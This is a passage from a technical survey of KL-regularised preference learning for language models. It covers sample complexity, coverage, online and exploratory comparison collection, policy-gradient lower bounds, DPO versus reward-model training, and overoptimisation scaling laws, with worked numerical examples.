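The conversion needs fewer samples when the best response has a clear lead. If the lead is at least Δ, the tilted policy's probability of giving a worse response falls exponentially in ηΔ, so η needs to grow only like log(1/ε)/Δ. If the tilted policy gives worse responses with probability κ and the learned policy has a regularised gap of g, the learned policy gives worse responses with probability at most max(e²κ, ηg). The sample size for plain reward therefore grows like 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, as long as K stays bounded.

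The regularised gap still has to be very small. In the earlier threshold example, the tilted policy at η = 9.1 gives the best response 90% of the time. A regularised gap of 0.005 guarantees that the learned policy gives it about 80% of the time, but a gap of 0.05 guarantees only 53%.

The learner still needs to see good responses, whichever conversion is used. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites proofs by Foster and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues that learning a reward-maximising policy can take exponentially many samples in the worst case, even when the learner collects new data. Their examples use a base policy that is unlikely to produce the best response even once.

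### Why KL can be both sufficient and insufficient

Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that KL regularisation cannot protect the plug-in policy from gaps in the data, while Wu and colleagues prove that the same policy learns efficiently. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues measure plain reward and allow η to be chosen separately for each dataset size, whereas Wu and colleagues measure the regularised gap and keep η fixed as the data grow.

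Both measures can be calculated for Huang and colleagues' two-prompt problem with 1,000 comparisons. When the fit favours the wrong one of the two rare responses, the plug-in policy has the following gaps:

| η | Regularised gap | Plain-reward shortfall from always giving the safe response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.107 |
| 6.9 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| 13.8 | 0.25 | 0.133 |
| 31.6 | 0.50 | 0.254 |

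At η = 1, the plug-in policy is almost exactly the tilted policy, as expected from Wu and colleagues' theorem for weak optimisation. It still loses 0.107 in plain reward because the tilted policy stays close to a mediocre base policy. Increasing η improves the tilted policy but gives more weight to the error on the rare response. By η = 13.8, e^η is about a million, far more than the number of comparisons, and the plug-in policy does badly on both measures.

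The rare responses in Huang and colleagues' theorem also become rarer as the number of comparisons, n, grows. For a fixed problem and a fixed η, n eventually exceeds e^η, and the regularised gap falls like 1/n.

A developer who wants high plain reward can keep the KL penalty but needs a pessimistic fitted reward. If p is the smallest base mass of the best responses on any prompt, the tilted policy's density ratio is at most 1/p, because Z is at least p exp(η r_max). With pessimism and observed rewards, reducing the shortfall to ε therefore takes at most of order XA/(pε²) samples, up to logarithms. This is the slow 1/ε² dependence, but the bound has no factor exponential in η, so η can be as large as plain reward requires.

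## Collecting comparisons from the improving policy

A pessimistic fit keeps the policy away from responses that annotators have seldom compared. Developers who can collect labels during training can instead ask annotators to compare responses from the current policy. This fills gaps in the data for the kinds of responses the policy is learning to give.

### One round of collection

In each round, developers sample pairs of responses, with at least one response in each pair from the current policy, and annotators mark the better response. Developers refit the reward to the enlarged dataset and optimise the policy against it. The KL penalty should still measure distance from the original base policy. If it measured distance from the previous round's policy, the inverse temperatures would add up across rounds.

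In the earlier three-response example, the base policy gives an excellent response a and a poor response c with probability 0.001 each, and an equally poor response b otherwise. The fit overestimated c's reward by 1.3, so at η = 9.1 the plug-in policy gave c 93% of the time. Suppose developers now collect 1,000 comparisons, each between a response from this policy and one from the base policy. About 930 of them compare c with b. The fitted reward predicts that c will win 79% of these, but c wins only about half, and refitting estimates c's reward with a standard error of 0.07. Another 61 compare a with b, so refitting estimates a's lead over b with a standard error of about 0.29.

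If the refitted reward model is close to the truth, the next policy produces response a about 90% of the time. A further 1,000 comparisons then bring the standard error for a down to 0.07 as well. Reaching the same precision by comparing only base-policy responses would take about 480,000 labels, because a appears in two of every thousand pairs.

Overestimates correct themselves in this way because optimisation makes the overestimated response common, but underestimates can persist. Suppose a had appeared in two early comparisons and lost both, which happens 7% of the time. The fit would then rank a below b, and the policy would almost never give it. Because one response in each pair comes from the base policy, a would still appear about once per 1,000 comparisons. If both responses came from the current policy, a would almost disappear from the data. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) warn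 in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that drawing both responses from the current policy can stop a learner from exploring when η is large, even if the base policy covers good responses well.

### Two batches of comparisons

Collecting comparisons need not take many rounds. The two-stage method that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024 collects comparisons of responses from the base policy, then from an intermediate policy, and fits the final reward model to both batches.

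Once the first batch has brought every reward error below 1/η, the rewards from the first and final fits differ by at most 2/η, so no policy between the target and the final policy gives any response more than e⁴, or about 55, times as often as the intermediate policy does. The second batch therefore represents the final policy well, however poorly the base policy did. Its size does not depend on the coverage coefficient D², and the total number of comparisons is of order

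max(η²D², η/ε) × log N,

apart from the usual factor of e^B. In the earlier bound for base-policy samples alone, ηD²/ε × log N, coverage multiplies the cost of accuracy. With η = 10 and D² = 1,000, and without the common factors, the two bounds are as follows:

| Regularised gap ε | Base policy only, ηD²/ε | Two stages, η²D² + η/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 100,100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 101,000 |
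| 0.001 | 10,000,000 | 110,000 |

The second batch saves no labels at ε = 1/η and about 99% of them at ε = 0.001. It cannot reduce the number of labels needed in the first batch, and D² can be very large. If each response has its own reward, D² is roughly one over the smallest base probability. Zhao and colleagues obtain the additive form only for this measure of coverage. Their bound for density ratios near the base policy is still multiplicative, and they leave open whether a better method could avoid this.

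### Offline, online and hybrid collection

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compares three settings for the KL-regularised objective with linear rewards. In the offline setting, the learner has a fixed dataset and uses pessimism. One version of the algorithm measures uncertainty relative to a chosen reference policy. With high probability, the learned policy is then at least as good as that reference on the regularised objective, regardless of what the data cover.

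In the online setting, the learner starts without data and collects a batch of comparisons in each round. The hybrid setting adds an existing dataset at the start, which is closer to practice. According to Xiong and colleagues, Meta began training Llama 2 with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout, while Anthropic collected new comparisons from updated models roughly every week.

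The online algorithm draws the two responses in each pair from different policies. The main policy is optimised for the current fitted reward, while an "enhancer" policy is used only to make the comparison informative. If the initial dataset already covers the target policy relative to the reference, the reference policy can serve as the enhancer, and no deliberate exploration is needed. Otherwise, the algorithm chooses the enhancer whose responses differ from the main policy's in the directions where the reward is most uncertain. A constraint keeps the enhancer close enough to the main policy that this uncertainty could justify the KL divergence between them.

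According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, this algorithm needs about d/ε² comparisons per round for at least about d rounds. With d = 4,096 features and one round a week, this would take nearly 80 years. The paper proposes a design that needs only two rounds. Half the pairs in each round come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen before training so that the comparisons measure every feature direction well. Computing this distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over the possible responses for every prompt, which would be difficult for free-form text.

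### How coverage improves from round to round

The same paper also explains why ordinary on-policy training can work without a special design. It studies policies of the form π₀(y) exp(θ·φ(y)), normalised for each prompt, and a version of DPO that draws both responses from the current policy and trains only on the newest batch. Let r_k be the largest distance that the analysis allows between the current parameters and the target's after k rounds. The proof shows that, with high probability,

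r_{k+1}² ≤ (κ/n) C(r_k).

Here n is the batch size, κ contains constants and logarithmic factors, and C(r) is the worst coverage coefficient for the target among policies within distance r of it. A policy closer to the target produces more informative comparisons, which bring the next policy even closer.

The general bound C(r) ≤ e^(2r) is enough to show the effect. With κ/n = 0.0004 and a starting distance of 5, four rounds give:

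| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 22,026 | 2.97 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 379 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 1.06 | 0.021 |

By the same formula, a single batch from the base policy would have to be about 21,000 times as large to reach 0.021. But with batches a quarter of the size, the bound after the first round would be 5.9, which is larger than the starting distance, so the guarantee would never improve.

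The theorem accordingly requires batches of at least order C(R), where R is the largest possible starting distance. For bounded rewards, the total number of comparisons for a parameter error of ε is then of order

max(R²/ε², C(R) log(R/ε)),

apart from logarithmic factors. The paper also proves that any method restricted to base-policy comparisons needs of order C(R)/ε² in the worst case. With C(R) = 20,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 2 million comparisons against about 78,000, if we ignore constants. When coverage improves quickly enough as the policy approaches the target, developers can save more by shrinking the batches after the first round and finishing with one batch large enough for the desired precision.

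### Regret and greedy sampling

Theorists usually judge repeated collection by its regret, which is the sum of the policies' gaps over T rounds. Regret grows like √T if the gap in round t falls like 1/√t, and like log T if the gap falls like 1/t. In the results below, regret includes the learned policy's gap but not the quality of the other response in the pair.

In this literature, "greedy sampling" means sampling from the plug-in policy without adding a bonus for uncertain responses. It still randomises, unlike the greedy policy that always gives the highest-scoring response. In the online algorithm of Wu and colleagues, each comparison pairs a response from the plug-in policy with one from the base policy, and the learner refits the reward after every label. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that regret on the KL-regularised objective is at most of order

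e^η d_E log(NT/δ).

The eluder dimension d_E measures how often reward functions that agree on all earlier comparisons can still disagree about a new pair. It can be large for rich classes of reward functions.

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension from the bound. As in the offline analysis, the gap in each round is at most η times a mean squared reward error under an intermediate policy, which here gives no response more than e^(2η) times as often as any earlier policy did. The errors under the earlier policies add up to at most a constant times log(NT/δ), so their average in round t is of order log(NT/δ)/t. Multiplying by ηe^(2η) and summing over rounds gives a regret of order

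ηe^(2η) log T log(NT/δ).

The same order holds for observed rewards and for Bradley–Terry comparisons. Wang and colleagues also trace the constants in the earlier proof and find that it too contains a factor of ηe^(2η), which Wu and colleagues omit from the shorter form in their theorem.

### When only the top-ranked response counts

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that a different kind of regret, "temperature-zero regret", can have a bounded total however many rounds there are. It is the shortfall in plain reward from giving the response that the fitted reward ranks highest, regardless of which responses the policy samples. In the president example at η = 1, this regret is zero once the fit ranks Ramaphosa above Zuma, although the policy still answers Zuma 77% of the time.

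The proof assumes that, for almost every prompt, each reward function in the class has a single best response whose reward exceeds that of any other response by at least some fixed amount. A wrong choice then loses at least that much reward, and its probability falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. These exponentially small errors sum to a finite total over all rounds.

This condition excludes ordinary linear or neural reward classes unless all their members already agree on the best response. In such a class, we can change one reward function gradually into another without leaving the class, so if the two disagreed about the best response, there would be a tie somewhere along the way. The constant can also be huge. For pairs, with rewards within B of their average under the base policy, the bound grows at least like e^(8ηB), which is about 26 billion at η = 3 and B = 1.

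Kang's simulations gave much better results than the bound guarantees. With six responses per prompt and η between 1 and 3, cumulative temperature-zero regret levelled off after about 100 rounds. Under the true reward, the best response led by at least 0.27 on every prompt, but the fitted class included a reward function that scored all responses equally, so the experiment did not satisfy the theorem's condition. This suggests that a clear lead under the true reward may matter more than a clear lead under every candidate reward function.

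### The dispute over deliberate exploration

Reinforcement learning algorithms often explore through optimism, the reverse of pessimism. They add a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain responses, so that the learner tries them and finds out how good they are. Wu and colleagues argue that KL regularisation can make these bonuses unnecessary. With rewards between 0 and 1, the regularised policy gives every response at least e^(−η) times its base probability, so greedy sampling keeps trying everything the base policy can produce.

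Xie and colleagues counter that this protection becomes negligible when η is large. They prove that for any η above about 11.6, there is a problem with just two responses on which online DPO can keep failing. With at least a constant probability, every policy in the first ½e^(η/8) rounds scores at least 1/8 below the optimum on the regularised objective. At η = 100, this is about 134,000 rounds.

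For example, suppose response a has reward 1 and base probability e^(−η/2), response b has reward 0, and the fitted reward model gives them equal rewards until annotators have compared them. At η = 20, the target policy gives response a more than 99.99% of the time, but developers have to sample about 11,000 pairs on average before response a appears. At η = 40, they have to sample about 240 million. Until response a appears, the policy stays equal to the base policy and falls about 0.5 short of the optimum. A learner that deliberately tried both responses would find the better one after a few comparisons.

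This is compatible with logarithmic regret because the bounds for greedy sampling contain factors exponential in η. These bounds describe how regret grows over time at a fixed η, and they allow for a very long wait before the learner sees the best response.

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to DPO. Each comparison pairs a response from the current policy with one from the base policy, and the training loss gains the term

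α Σ log π(y′ᵢ),

where the y′ᵢ are the base-policy responses collected so far. Minimising this term moves probability away from what the base policy usually says and towards responses that the labels have not ruled out. In the two-response case, it would move probability from b to a before a had ever appeared. If a then lost its comparisons, the ordinary DPO loss would push it back down.

XPO's guarantee depends on the "coverability" C_cov, the largest density ratio of any policy in the class relative to the best possible data distribution. The learner does not need to know this distribution. When there are only two possible responses, C_cov is at most 2, however rare one of them is under the base policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the reward range, XPO reaches a regularised gap of ε with about C_cov/ε² comparisons, without a factor of e^η.

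Exploration still cannot search all possible text, because C_cov is as unmanageable as all-policy coverage when the class contains a separate policy for every possible response. The bonus helps when the structure of the policy class or reward model makes labels on some responses informative about others. Xie and colleagues prove a more general bound that uses this structure and gives manageable sample sizes for linear problems. Their loss is also harder to minimise than it looks, especially when η is large.

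The evidence from language models is weak so far. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds of XPO and of iterative DPO from the same Llama-3-8B model. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two automated tests of chat quality, XPO scored 29.4% and 27.2%, while iterative DPO scored 27.3% and 24.9%. They caution that changing the random seed can shift win rates by three or four points. An existing model, trained by comparing the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1% on Arena-Hard, but it used four times as many generated responses.

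Wang and colleagues make the disagreement more precise by comparing regret bounds. An optimistic algorithm has regret of order η d_E log(NT/δ), so the greedy bound is smaller when e^(2η) log T is below d_E. With a million rounds and an eluder dimension of 10,000, the greedy bound is smaller up to η of about 3.3, ignoring constants. As η grows further, the optimistic bound levels off at about √(d_E T), while the greedy bound keeps growing exponentially.

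Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find a similar pattern for optimism in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, where there are K options with separate rewards. Ignoring other logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order ηK log²T. When η is large, regret grows like √(KT) and no longer depends on η.

Simulations support the idea of a crossover, but they are tiny compared with language modelling. Wang and colleagues used three prompts, three responses and observed rewards, and varied η from 0.5 to 2,000. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had much lower regret than the optimistic algorithm at small and moderate η, but higher regret at large η. In Wu and colleagues' simulations at η = 1, regret grew at a similar rate with both methods but was slightly lower with optimism. The two studies used different problems and bonuses, so they do not settle which method is better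 at small η.

For developers who want the best response to dominate, the base policy's probability of producing it is a better guide than e^η to how hard it will be to find. In the threshold example with p = 0.001, the required η is 9.1 and the factor e^(2η) is 80 million, yet the base policy produces the best response about once in 1,000 draws. Greedy collection can find it as long as one response in each pair comes from the base policy. At p = 10⁻⁹, the response would take about a billion draws to appear on a single prompt, which is impractical. Developers would then need a reward model that has learned from other comparisons to recognise promising kinds of response, and a way to make the policy try them.

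## Whether training reaches the optimum

Most of the guarantees assume an optimisation oracle, a procedure that returns the exact tilted policy for any reward. Developers instead adjust a network's weights in many small steps, using responses that the current policy produces. Even with a perfect reward, training can take an extremely long time if the policy rarely produces the best response.

### Base mass and the gradient signal

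The usual training methods follow the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the objective fastest. REINFORCE, the simplest version, samples responses and adjusts each one's probability according to its reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) builds on REINFORCE, and Ouyang and colleagues used it for InstructGPT.

Suppose that each response has its own adjustable score θ_y and that π(y) is proportional to exp(θ_y). For one prompt, the derivative of the KL-regularised objective is

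∂J/∂θ_y = π(y) [f(y) − E_π f], where f(y) = r(y) − (1/η) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The bracket measures how much better the response is than the policy's average, after the penalty. Because of the factor π(y), a response with probability p gets a signal of order p, however good it is.

Take two responses with rewards 1 and 0 and leave out the penalty. If each step changes the scores by α times the derivative, the better response needs about

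(1/α) [1/(2p) + log(1/p)]

steps to rise from a small probability p to 50%. With α = 0.2, this takes 33 steps from p = 0.1, about 2,500 from p = 0.001 and 2.5 million from p = 10⁻⁶. The η that makes the best response likely at the exact optimum grows only like log(1/p), but training time grows like 1/p. A KL penalty doesn't speed this up. It has no effect at the base policy and then pulls the policy back.

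These figures assume exact gradients, but developers estimate the gradient from samples. Huang, Jiang and colleagues point out that if only correct responses earn a reward, the estimate is zero unless the batch contains a correct response. At p = 0.001, a batch of 256 responses contains at least one 23% of the time. A learned reward model scores every response, so the estimate is rarely zero, but the estimate gives no direct information about responses the policy hasn't produced. In a language model, responses share parameters, so training on similar responses can speed up or slow down learning.

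### A computational lower bound

Better exploration can reduce the number of labels needed without reducing the amount of sampling. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count these costs separately. They study policies that tilt the base policy by a linear reward. Let C_max be the target policy's largest density ratio to the base policy. For rewards with a range of 1 and at least about η³ features, they prove that any algorithm must, in the worst case, either request rewards for a number of responses equal to at least an eighth of all possible ones, or draw at least of order

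min(C_max, e^(η/2))

responses from the model. In the threshold example, where tilting raised a response from 0.1% to 90%, C_max is 900.

The proof uses a problem with one high-reward response that the base policy rarely gives. A learner can tilt the policy in different directions, but this response becomes likely only if the direction nearly matches the true reward weights, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of features. The learner can instead sample from the base policy until the response appears, which takes about C_max draws.

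The reward in this framework can come from a program that checks answers or from a person. The bound limits computation, not the number of labels. XPO needs few labels on such linear problems, but nobody knows whether a learner can minimise XPO's loss in a reasonable time.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few labels and a number of draws that grows in proportion to C_max, apart from other polynomial factors. It draws many pairs from the base policy but requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ in a direction that earlier pairs left uncertain. It then explores with a tilted policy that ignores estimated reward differences in the remaining uncertain directions. To sample from this policy, it draws responses from the base policy and accepts some of them. It samples from the final policy in the same way, so each response a user receives takes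 about C_max draws. They prove that no algorithm that explores only with policies from the original class can combine few labels with polynomial running time, so changing the training loss cannot replace this extra sampling.

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, read the lower bound as a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can add to a language model. They interpret the exponential term as what a brute-force alternative would require, although it only limits how large C_max can be. They argue that the ceiling arises partly because models work from an ever-longer history of their own actions. When they gave Qwen3-4B the current state of a puzzle instead, its success rate after training rose from 2.5% to 76.1% on Sokoban and from 0.2% to 75.0% on Futoshiki. A program can check these puzzles and describe their state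 exactly, which would be much harder to do for an ordinary conversation.

### The base-model barrier for policy gradients

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, reach a similar conclusion about responses that a model builds token by token. Each prompt has one correct response of N tokens from a vocabulary of k, and only that exact response earns a reward. If the base policy gives the correct response with probability a, their variant of the policy gradient raises this to 1 − ε with about

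(1/a + 1/ε)/γ²

reward queries, apart from logarithms. Here γ is the margin by which the features separate each correct token from the alternatives.

The number of queries needed to reduce the average error over all prompts depends on the hardest ones. Suppose the base policy gives the correct response with probability 0.01 on 95% of prompts and does no better than random tokens on the rest. Reducing the average error to 10% then takes on the order of 100/γ² queries. Reducing it to 1% takes on the order of k^N/γ², where k is the vocabulary size and N is the response length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a response of 100 tokens, k^N is about 10⁴⁷⁰. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no algorithm with the same access can do much better in the worst case. A little more pretraining does not always avoid the problem either, because in the worst case the labelled examples needed to lift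 the hardest prompts above chance would already bring the average error close to the target.

Rewarding partial responses removes the need for exponentially many queries. If a program can check the response after every token, on the order of (Nk + 1/ε)/γ² queries are enough, and Nk is only 5 million in the example.

The rewards in this analysis are binary and verifiable, but the lower bound also covers queries to a learned reward model. Even if annotators provide enough comparisons to fit an accurate reward model, finding the responses it scores highly could still be infeasible. However, a learned reward may give partly correct answers intermediate scores, which would make the search easier than the theorem assumes.

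### How coverage can collapse during training

The gradient depends on the current policy, so a good base policy does not guarantee fast training. Suppose the base policy gives an excellent response (reward 1) with probability 1/6 and a decent one (reward 0.9) with probability 1/2, and divides the rest evenly among a million poor responses (reward 0). The decent response starts with a stronger signal because it is three times as common. As its score rises, it takes probability from the excellent response as well as from the poor ones. With exact gradients, α = 0.2 and no penalty, training goes as follows:

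| Steps | Excellent | Decent | Poor | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 50% | 33.3% | 0.62 |
| 140 | 5.9% | 88% | 5.9% | 0.85 |
| 16,000 | 0.24% | 99.7% | under 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 39,000 | 50% | 50% | 0.2% | 0.95 |

The reward never falls, but it stays near 0.90 for tens of thousands of steps. Thirteen draws from the untrained model would have included the excellent response 90% of the time. If the decent response has reward 0.95 instead of 0.9, the probability of the excellent one falls to about one in 60 million and takes about 11 billion steps to reach 50%.

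Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse and prove that a KL penalty does not prevent it. For any target shortfall ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt in which the base policy gives the best response at least a sixth of the time. REINFORCE runs with exact gradients, a learning rate of at most 1/5 and any η, including no penalty at all. Before the policy settles within ε of the best plain reward, the expected number of draws until a best response appears must grow from at most 6 to

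exp(Θ(1/√ε)).

The number of training steps is at least of the same order, and grows further as α and ε shrink.

The penalty fails because it has to be weak. The policy must be able to move far from the base policy to come within ε of the best reward, so the penalty coefficient 1/η can be at most of order ε. A penalty this weak pulls the policy back strongly only after the best response has become exponentially rare.

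The theorem takes the reward as given, so errors in a learned reward would be a further problem. It describes a worst case in which every response has its own score. Huang and colleagues expect collapse in more complex training too, but the theorem does not show how often it happens in language models.

### Resetting the reference policy

Their remedy is to divide training into rounds and measure the KL penalty in each round from the latest policy. If each round is optimised exactly, the final policy is the same as after one round with a larger η. With gradient training, this keeps each round's target close to that round's starting policy, so a strong penalty can protect coverage while the policy still moves far over many rounds.

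The rounds need not be exact. Let C be the base policy's response coverage, as in the comparison with best-of-N sampling. If each of T rounds ends within a KL divergence of

1/(64 C T² log(eT))

of its target, the final shortfall in plain reward is at most log(2C)/(ηT). On most prompts, every policy along the way also gives the best responses at least half as often as the base policy did. For C = 6, η = 1 and a shortfall of 0.01, this means 249 rounds, each within about 6 × 10⁻⁹ of its target, which is a very strict requirement.

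For policies and rewards that are linear in the same fixed features, a simplified version of PPO with resets can meet it. If B bounds the size of the rewards, setting η = 1/B keeps every probability within a constant factor of its value at the start of the round. Training then takes on the order of CB³/ε³ gradient steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, instead of a number exponential in 1/√ε. In this analysis, PPO's usual clipping, which limits the weight of any one sample, mainly reduces noise and does little to make the optimum easier to reach. Huang and colleagues note that methods used to train the DeepSeek and Kimi models already include resets or an equivalent.

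When the reward is learned from comparisons, resets can amplify its errors, a risk the theorem does not address. The amplification grows with the total optimisation strength over all rounds, so developers have to limit that total.

### Experiments that change the base probability

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the role of base mass directly. They trained models to produce a particular film quotation, with a reward only for the complete string. Before this training, they fine-tuned one copy of each model to make the quotation more likely and another to suppress it. The table gives the probability of the quotation before and after reinforcement learning:

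| Model | Unmodified: before | Unmodified: after | Made more likely: before | Made more likely: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

Every suppressed model stayed at zero. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. Clay and colleagues say the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, but the probability it gave the quotation rose about twentyfold. The 1/p rule would predict such slow progress, and longer training might have succeeded.

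A second experiment used one problem from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training and 10.2% after training with a reward for the final answer. Qwen2-7B had started with nearly the same probability of producing the quotation and reached 99.9%, so the probability before training does not by itself determine the probability after it. The models, tasks and training runs all differed.

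Partial credit made a large difference. When another language model rewarded five intermediate steps of the AIME solution, the success rate rose to 92.2%. In the quotation task, a reward based on similarity to the target string raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate to nearly 50%. But the copy that Clay and colleagues had trained not to solve the AIME problem never gave the right answer, even with partial credit. Its average reward rose to about 0.6 as it relearned intermediate steps.

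All these rewards were verifiable or relied on a known solution. A reward model trained on comparisons would help in the same way only if it reliably ranked partly good responses above bad ones.

### Skipping the reward model

DPO avoids the search for good responses, because it trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. If a response wins a comparison and each response has its own score, one gradient step on the DPO loss raises the winner's score in proportion to

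(1/η) σ(−m),

where m is the reward difference that the policy currently implies. The policy's probability does not appear as a factor, so a rare response gets a full-sized signal, as long as annotators have compared it. DPO learns nothing directly about responses missing from the data.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two-stage method with DPO for rewards with d_R linear features and policies with d_P. With exact optimisation, its bounds on the shortfall in plain reward are of order √(d_R/n) for the two-stage method and ηd_P/n for DPO, excluding the loss in reward caused by the KL penalty. The two-stage bound does not depend on η, so that method can use a very large η to remove the loss from the penalty. For DPO the best choice is η = √(n/d_P), which gives a bound of order √(d_P/n). With 100,000 comparisons, 1,000 reward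 features and 10,000 policy features, the bounds are 0.10 for the two-stage method and 0.32 for DPO, ignoring constants and coverage.

At a fixed η, DPO's bound shrinks faster than RLHF's as n grows, and Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO has the advantage when data are plentiful. But if the policy class consists of the tilted policies of the reward class, both methods return the same policy, so the difference between the bounds must come from the analysis. The faster rates for the KL-regularised objective then apply to both methods.

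They also analyse approximate optimisation. When gradient descent fits the reward, each step multiplies the remaining squared error by 1 − 1/n, whereas for DPO the factor is 1 − 1/(ηn). With n = 10,000 and η = 10, halving the error takes about 6,900 steps for the reward and 69,000 for DPO. In the policy stage of the two-stage method, the gap shrinks like ηe^(−t) after t steps.

This last rate requires at least as many policy features as there are possible responses to all the prompts in the data, and each step uses an exact gradient over all those responses. If every response has its own score, the update is the ordinary policy gradient with a particular step size. Because the rate omits constants, progress may therefore still be very slow, as Huang and colleagues describe.

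### When the reward or policy class is too small

The two methods can differ even with unlimited data. Liu and colleagues describe a split between representation error, which comes from what each model class can express, and statistical error. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out the first part for the KL-regularised objective, assuming exact optimisation:

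| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the tilted policy | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class does not | The two-stage method is at least as good | Either can be better |

When the policy class is too small, the two-stage method still learns the right reward and then finds the best available policy for it. DPO finds the policy that best predicts the comparisons, and that policy can have a lower value. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy does not always close this gap. When the reward class is too small, the two-stage method loses information that DPO can keep. Nika and colleagues find the same pattern. If the best linear reward is wrong by up to e, their two-stage bound includes a term of 2e that more data cannot remove, while DPO's extra term can shrink as η grows with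 n.

It is hard to say which case is more realistic. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion, which suggests that the reward class may be smaller than the policy class. But judging a response can be much simpler than writing one, so a small reward model may still be adequate.

When the reward is simple, fitting a reward model can also take fewer comparisons than DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which only k of d reward features matter. With n comparisons, a reward fit that searches for the best k features has an error of order (k log d)/n, apart from other logarithmic factors, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. For d = 4,096 and k = 10, d/n is about 49 times (k log d)/n. The search takes a lot of computation, and a more practical fit has an error of order √((k log d)/n).

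### The dispute over conditional equivalence

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two methods agree only under a further condition: for every pair in the data, the tilted policy must give the preferred response more often than the rejected one. The president example violates this condition at η = 1.

With Bradley–Terry labels and unlimited data, however, DPO reaches the tilted policy whether or not the condition holds. In the president example, the right answer wins 73% of comparisons. The DPO loss is smallest when the implied reward difference is 1, and the policy that implies this difference outputs "Ramaphosa" 23% of the time, the same rate as the tilted policy. Shi and colleagues' result for adequate model classes does not require the condition, and Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds without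 it.

The argument that DPO and the two-stage method diverge relies on one response winning every comparison. In that case, neither the DPO loss nor the reward model's loss has a finite minimum, so the two-stage method has the same problem as DPO unless developers limit the reward.

The condition is more useful as a check on whether the shared target is good enough. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at η = 10. On average, η times the reward difference was only 0.20, while the base policy's log-odds had a standard deviation of 47. These log-odds compare whole responses, so length differences probably account for much of the spread. But the exact optimum would still give the rejected response the higher probability in nearly half the pairs.

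They propose adding to the DPO loss a margin that is larger when the base policy gives both responses low probability. To test it, they first fine-tuned the base policy on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO scored between 15% and 17% on a length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval 2 without the margin, and between 24% and 28% with it. With the original base policy, the scores were much closer, at 25.1% without the margin and 26.6% with it. The margin changes the target, so the improvement does not mean that training came closer to the tilted policy.

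## How gains grow with comparisons and divergence

A policy that moves further from the base policy can get more reward, but it also relies more on the fitted reward. Developers therefore have to choose a divergence that suits the number of comparisons they have.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this trade-off with a simulated annotator. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" reward and labelled the comparisons. They fitted reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to up to 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a language model against each one. With d = √KL(π‖π₀), the gain in true reward over the starting policy followed

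d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-N, the peak comes at d = α/(2β), where the gain is half of what the initial slope would predict. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000.

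The constants changed smoothly with reward model size, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clean pattern for dataset size. More comparisons led to a higher true reward, although reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using 8,000 different comparisons helped, but making four passes through the same 2,000 did not.

Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the true reward at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used much more divergence than best-of-N, so a KL budget chosen for one may not suit the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4 win rates replace the true reward.

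### Where the square root comes from

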